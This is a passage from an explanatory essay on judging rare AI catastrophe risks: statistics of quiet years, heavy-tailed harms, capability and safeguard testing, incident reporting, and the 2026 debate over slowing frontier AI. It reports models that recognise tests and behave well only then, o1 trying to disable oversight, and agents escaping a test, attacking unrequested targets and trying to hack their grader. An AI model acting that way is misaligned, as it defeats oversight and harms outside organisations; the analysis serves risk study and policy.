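Four quiet years are therefore compatible with any annual risk from zero to 53%. The 53% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high. The limit would fall below 10% only after 29 quiet years, and below 1% only after about 300.

The record does slightly favour a low risk over a high one. The chance of four quiet years would be 99.6% (0.999⁴) if the annual risk were 0.1%, and 65.6% (0.9⁴) if it were 10%, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now give the 0.1% risk a probability of about 60%. In the earlier example, the successful trial of the council's letter-writing tool favoured the vendor's claim by 16 to 1. It would take about 27 quiet years to favour the 0.1% risk over the 10% risk that strongly.

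A common harm is easier to measure. If criminals using AI to clone voices cheated 1 in 1,000 people a year in a city of a million, the police could count about 1,000 cases in one year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. If banks then introduced a new check and the rate halved, the drop would be clear within months. It makes sense to collect evidence first in this case because the harm is frequent and visible and most victims can recover from it. Newsom's preference for rules on "specific, known risks" suits harms like this one, but a policy on rare disasters can't rely on it alone.

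### Three ways the record can mislead

The calculation assumed a constant risk, but AI systems change every year. Suppose instead that the annual risk of a catastrophe started at 0.5% and doubled each year, to 1%, 2% and 4%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would still be 93%. If the doubling continued for three more years, to 8%, 16% and 32%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those three years would be 47%. The doubling is hypothetical, and better safeguards could make the risk fall instead. In either case, the safety record of 2023's models is weak evidence about the models of 2027.

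Some harms are also *heavy-tailed*, which means that rare, enormous events account for most of the total damage. Imagine that AI causes a $1 billion accident once in 10 years on average, a $100 billion accident once in 100 years, and a $10 trillion accident once in 1,000 years. The expected damage each year is then:

(0.1 × $1 billion) + (0.01 × $100 billion) + (0.001 × $10,000 billion) = $11.1 billion

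The two larger kinds of accident account for 99% of this sum, but there is a 96% chance that neither would happen in any given four years. An official who averaged the damage over four years would probably get less than a twentieth of the true figure. Measuring the damage more precisely wouldn't help, because the larger accidents would be missing from the record.

Anyone alive to study the historical record will see no human extinction in it, whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the *anthropic shadow* in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. Philosophers dispute this, including Teruji Thomas, who argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the effect doesn't bias estimates from the historical record. The disagreement matters little for SB 53, because an accident that killed 50 people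 would leave witnesses. Resolving it wouldn't settle much about extinction either, because even if Thomas is right, four years without a catastrophe favor the lower risk by only the 1.5 to 1 already calculated.

### What people can check beforehand

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and people can examine some of them separately. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a terrorist group tries to make a biological weapon with an AI model. There is a 50% chance that the model knows enough to help, a 20% chance that the group gets past its safeguards, and a 10% chance that the rest of the plan succeeds. The chance of an attack is:

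0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the true chance that a group will try. But testers can measure what information the model can provide and how often they get past its safeguards. If they found that a new version's safeguards failed 80% of the time instead of 20%, the risk would be four times as high, provided nothing else had changed. Officials could act on that increase without knowing whether the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% or from 0.001% to 0.004%.

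Capability tests of this kind had already produced worrying results in 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The virology test is a surrogate measure, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. The working group recommends asking about *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. A randomised trial could measure this by comparing how novices with the model and novices with only the internet perform on a harmless laboratory task.

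Testing how a model will choose to behave is harder, because some models can tell when they are in a test. Suppose a model would try to switch off its monitoring in 5% of real situations where it had the chance. If it behaved the same way in tests, 100 tests would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. If it instead recognised 95% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only 0.25% of tests. The chance of catching it would fall to 22%, so a clean result would be very weak evidence of safety.

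OpenAI found that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which researchers had given it information indicating that it was being monitored and would be shut down. The working group thought such behaviour probably posed no immediate risk at the time. But o1 is an old model, and a newer one that never did this in a test might be safer or might just be better at recognising tests. A failed test still shows that a model can misbehave, but a pass loses its value as evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test.

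Developers can partly get around this by making tests resemble ordinary work and by monitoring models in real use. They can also test safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, an engineer can check whether the computers running a model have no route to the internet, or whether the company can shut the model down within a minute. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut models down, and an auditor could have asked for a demonstration.

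Near misses are the most direct evidence because they happen in the real world and people witness them. Airlines have long learned from them, and NASA runs a confidential system for reporting aviation safety incidents, so regulators don't have to rely only on crashes. If, as a guess, 1 in 100 serious escapes by AI agents would lead to a catastrophe, ten escapes a year would mean an annual risk of about 10%, and one would mean 1%. If new safeguards cut the number from ten to one, officials would notice within a year or two. With only a record of catastrophes, they would probably need decades to see the difference. Reports of escapes can also rise because companies are looking harder, but the count would still change when the danger did.

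From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition, the summary could leave out the Hugging Face hack, and a legislator who saw few incidents in it might think little had gone wrong. The legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to report serious escapes from tests and thefts of models whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required this for incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm.

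## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Until the summer of 2026, warnings that AI agents might slip out of human control rested mostly on laboratory tests and argument. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real cases. In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. An older argument against such a delay is that more people would die, because the same models could lead to cures.

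### The incidents of July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

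In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

Researchers had long predicted that a capable system might pursue a goal by means its makers never authorised, and this has now happened. They also predicted that such a system could do catastrophic damage before anyone stopped it, which nobody has observed. If 1 in 100 serious escapes would lead to a catastrophe, someone who used to expect one escape a decade and now expects one a year should raise their estimate of the annual risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they have learned little about the 1 in 100 figure, and might even lower it, because people contained the agents. The incident is also weaker evidence about agents doing office work, because OpenAI had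 assigned these agents hacking tasks.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like his promise of cures, this is a forecast. Its date is much nearer, September 2027 at the latest, but he says only that agents could do this, so the absence of such an attack by then wouldn't prove him wrong.

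### Amodei's proposal and its opponents

Amodei also wants to slow down because AI has begun to help build its successors, which he thinks could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second would need government help, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

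The plan doesn't call for a halt to training. Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He believes a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone and researchers would have learned little from them.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which began inside a company's own test.

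President Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

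Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed Amodei's outlook for longer. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that the way to develop it safely is in the open. Openness would let more people find a model's faults but would not give them more time to do so.

Despite his refusal, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including Nvidia, at the White House on 29 September that supports internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible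 and undesirable".

By the start of December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the law was only an outline and the accord remained voluntary. Companies were still releasing models, and the blog thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently released two and had proposed a way to measure the pace of progress. Under the proposal, companies would publish changes over time in their models' *perplexity*, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. This would let outsiders see whether progress had slowed, though a model can also become more dangerous through later training or better tools.

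### Andreessen's claim

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", without estimating how many. He called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

His claim holds only if future AI will prevent many deaths, slowing its development will postpone those benefits, and faster development won't cause even more deaths. He may be right about the first two. But slowing frontier AI would mostly postpone gains that nobody has measured yet, and it need not take away anything that already works. Swedish radiologists could keep the software that helps them read mammograms, and Kenyan clinics could keep an assistant built on a model from 2024.

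### Bostrom's case for launching soon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies the argument. Bostrom is best known for warning that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could destroy humanity, and he still thinks it might. But he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day without it.

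He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes it will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now rather than never then increases life expectancy if the chance of failure, x, satisfies:

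(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also doesn't account for how the years are distributed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would result in an average of 42 years, so it would also count as better than never launching. Bostrom later adds several considerations that this simple version leaves out.

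His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay, from which these cases come:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with future years discounted by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 29 years |
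| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years |

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and in 80% of those cases they would have lived to benefit from a successful launch, so waiting lowers their chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months.

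The top row shows how much the model's result can depend on one assumption. If safety never improves and the risk is 50%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people also care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom finds that the answer would change back if life after the launch were twice as good.

The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for evaluating short delays. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.76% of 8.2 billion people. The actual rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. In the first few years, more than three times as many people therefore die in the model as would in reality. With the actual death rate, rising slowly as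 today's population ages, the best delay in the eight-month example becomes about ten years. If safety research halved the risk every year, the best delay would grow from 2.6 years to about 4.3.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until a dangerous system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study such a system directly. Amodei also thinks time is worth more when there are capable models to study, and he asks for a delay of similar length. They differ mainly on when to slow down. Amodei thinks today's models already justify it, while Bostrom might save the delay for a later model.

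Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. AI development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI progress could be dangerously sudden afterward. A temporary pause might also become permanent, although he thinks competition makes this unlikely unless one body controls the decision. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

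### Growth against extinction

Bostrom counts years of life, whereas Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had earlier asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In Bostrom's summary of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance each year of killing everyone.

For example, suppose AI raises what people consume by 10% a year, carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI then gives them a benefit worth 0.1 years of consumption. The expected loss from the risk is 1% of six, or 0.06, which is smaller than the benefit, so they should accept the risk. They should stop if they value a year of life at more than ten years of consumption, because the expected loss would then exceed 0.1.

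When that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. A second car usually adds less to someone's life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. As people get richer, they therefore gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying.

Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption only when people are about 55 times as rich. That takes around 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is about one in three. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%. Under that assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction.

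Both cases have the same growth rate and annual danger. The acceptable risk is 33% in one and 4% in the other because they differ in how much people would enjoy more wealth, and nobody has observed a society 55 times as rich as today's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a danger that increases as AI raises output, and confirms that life becomes increasingly valuable relative to consumption when the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

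When Jones also assumes that AI could lengthen life, much higher risks become acceptable. People who are already rich have little use for more money, but they may still want more years of life. If AI would double someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, they could accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death without lowering their life expectancy. The case for speed therefore depends much more on the promise of medical advances than on economic growth.

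These models can also leave out alternatives. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds growth that would happen without AI and the option of pausing to make AI safer. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because the planner no longer has to choose between dangerous growth and no growth. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice for some inputs.

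Governments could also spend more on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year over 20 years, which is around 5% of American output per person. Jones's model justifies spending at least 1% of output a year in most of the cases he considers, even when it gives no weight to future generations. The right amount depends on how well the spending works, which is as uncertain as the benefit of a delay.

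### A break-even calculation

A simpler sum shows how large a cut in extinction risk would make up for a year's delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI has a 50% chance of preventing half of those deaths, the expected cost of delaying it by a year is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 60 million = 15 million lives

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The delay therefore saves as many expected lives as it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by:

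15 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.18 percentage points

If a year of safety work cut the risk by a tenth, a 10% risk would fall by one percentage point, more than five times the reduction needed. A 1% risk would fall by only 0.1 points, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The break-even figure also changes with the inputs:

| Assumption | Expected cost of a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
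|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of preventing half of deaths | 15 million lives | 0.18 points |
| 5% chance of preventing a tenth of deaths | 300,000 lives | 0.004 points |
| As in the first row, but the cures arrive only three months later | 3.75 million lives | 0.05 points |
| As in the first row, but counting years, with 15 for each person saved and 40 for each person extinction would kill | 225 million years of life | 0.07 points |
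| 50% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years, otherwise 40 | 42 billion years of life | 0.7 points |

Counting years instead of deaths lowers the figure in the fourth row because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children. The last row has the highest figure. It would be much higher, requiring a delay to cut the risk by 13 percentage points, if the calculation counted the long lives lost by people who die waiting but only 40 years for each victim of extinction. That would be a mistake because, if AI might give everyone 1,400 years, extinction would take that chance away from all 8.2 billion people.

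The third row accounts for the chance that a year's delay in AI would delay medicine by less than a year. Drug developers say their bottlenecks are trials and missing data. If hospitals and laboratories spent the year collecting that data, a later AI might make up the lost time quickly.

The table counts only people who have already been born. If extinction also counts as a loss for the 130 million people who would be born each year for the next 1,000 years, the first row's figure falls to about 0.01 points. Counting much longer futures would make almost any delay worthwhile, even one that impoverished everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that would justify such extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing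 catastrophes.

Demographers have measured the numbers of deaths and people alive. Nobody has verified the other important inputs: the chance that AI will prevent deaths on this scale, how long a slowdown would postpone the cures, the chance of extinction, and how much a year of work would reduce that chance. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in all science, during which people don't face the new dangers that science might create. But if they learn nothing during the pause, they may face the same dangers when it ends. A slowdown in AI therefore needs to produce safer systems, or at least better knowledge of which ones are dangerous.

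### Whether speculative gains and risks should count equally

Supporters of faster development can fairly object that if an unproven risk of extinction counts, an unproven cure for ageing should count too. A government can't dismiss Amodei's cures as speculative and then treat his warnings as established. The break-even sum already counts both, and its result can favour either speed or delay. But a government need not give them the same probability, because the evidence for one may be better than the evidence for the other.

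People who favour caution often reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas a postponed cure still arrives. But it arrives too late for anyone who dies waiting, and those deaths are just as irreversible. The break-even calculation already includes every death on both sides, so irreversibility is an extra reason to wait only if extinction also destroys something besides the lives of people now living, such as future generations or everything humanity has built.

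Waiting can also have *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. For example, an AI system might be equally likely to carry a 1% or a 30% chance of extinction, and a year of tests would show which. Launching immediately carries an average risk of 15.5%. If the company waits and launches only if the tests show the lower figure, the risk is 0.5%, but the company gives up the system's benefits in the other half of cases. In those cases, it could keep working on the system until it was safer.

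Waiting loses its value if the tests are misleading, which is a real possibility when models can recognise a test, or if nobody would act on a bad result. Waiting also has risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay would expose them for longer. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI had a 50% chance of removing them, a year's delay would add 0.05 points of risk. The cut needed in the first row of the table would rise from 0.18 points to 0.23.

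A different objection concerns who may take the gamble, however good the odds. A patient can consent to risky surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population to consent to superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. He doubts that many of them would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey.

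Nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to a delay, either. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. The median person is a little over 30, so in a world vote the young and healthy could decide for those who have no time to wait. That is a serious problem with majority consent, but a vote would still give dying people more say than they have when a few companies decide for everyone.

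Some people who could be harmed by a delay would still accept one. Emma Pierson, the computer scientist with a high inherited risk of breast cancer, wrote that she would accept a later cure, even if it meant losing her fertility, to make sure that "we do not lose the things that make cancer worth curing" (quoted in Transformer). Her concern is the kind of world a cured patient would live in, which a count of deaths does not measure. She speaks only for herself, and someone with a year to live might reasonably choose differently.

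### Warnings from people with something to sell

Many of the people who disagree about the pace of AI have money at stake in it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and Huang's company sells chips to the firms that would have to slow down. Amodei might also benefit from his warning, though less obviously. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A coordinated slowdown could help the leader keep its lead. A warning about extreme danger also suggests to investors that the product is extremely powerful, although Anthropic also had legal reasons to include some warnings in its prospectus. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

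This is a good reason to give Amodei's word less weight, but not to dismiss the danger. METR's findings about the July attack would be the same if he had never written about it, and Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by disclosing its own models' break-ins. He also concedes that a leading company like his speeds up the whole field, which is awkward for him to admit.

Karpf agrees that competition for profit makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's proposed law would partly meet that objection. Until a law exists, Amodei's commitments are more informative when keeping them requires a sacrifice. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators published a finding that made the company postpone a profitable model, that would be much better evidence of his sincerity than either essay.
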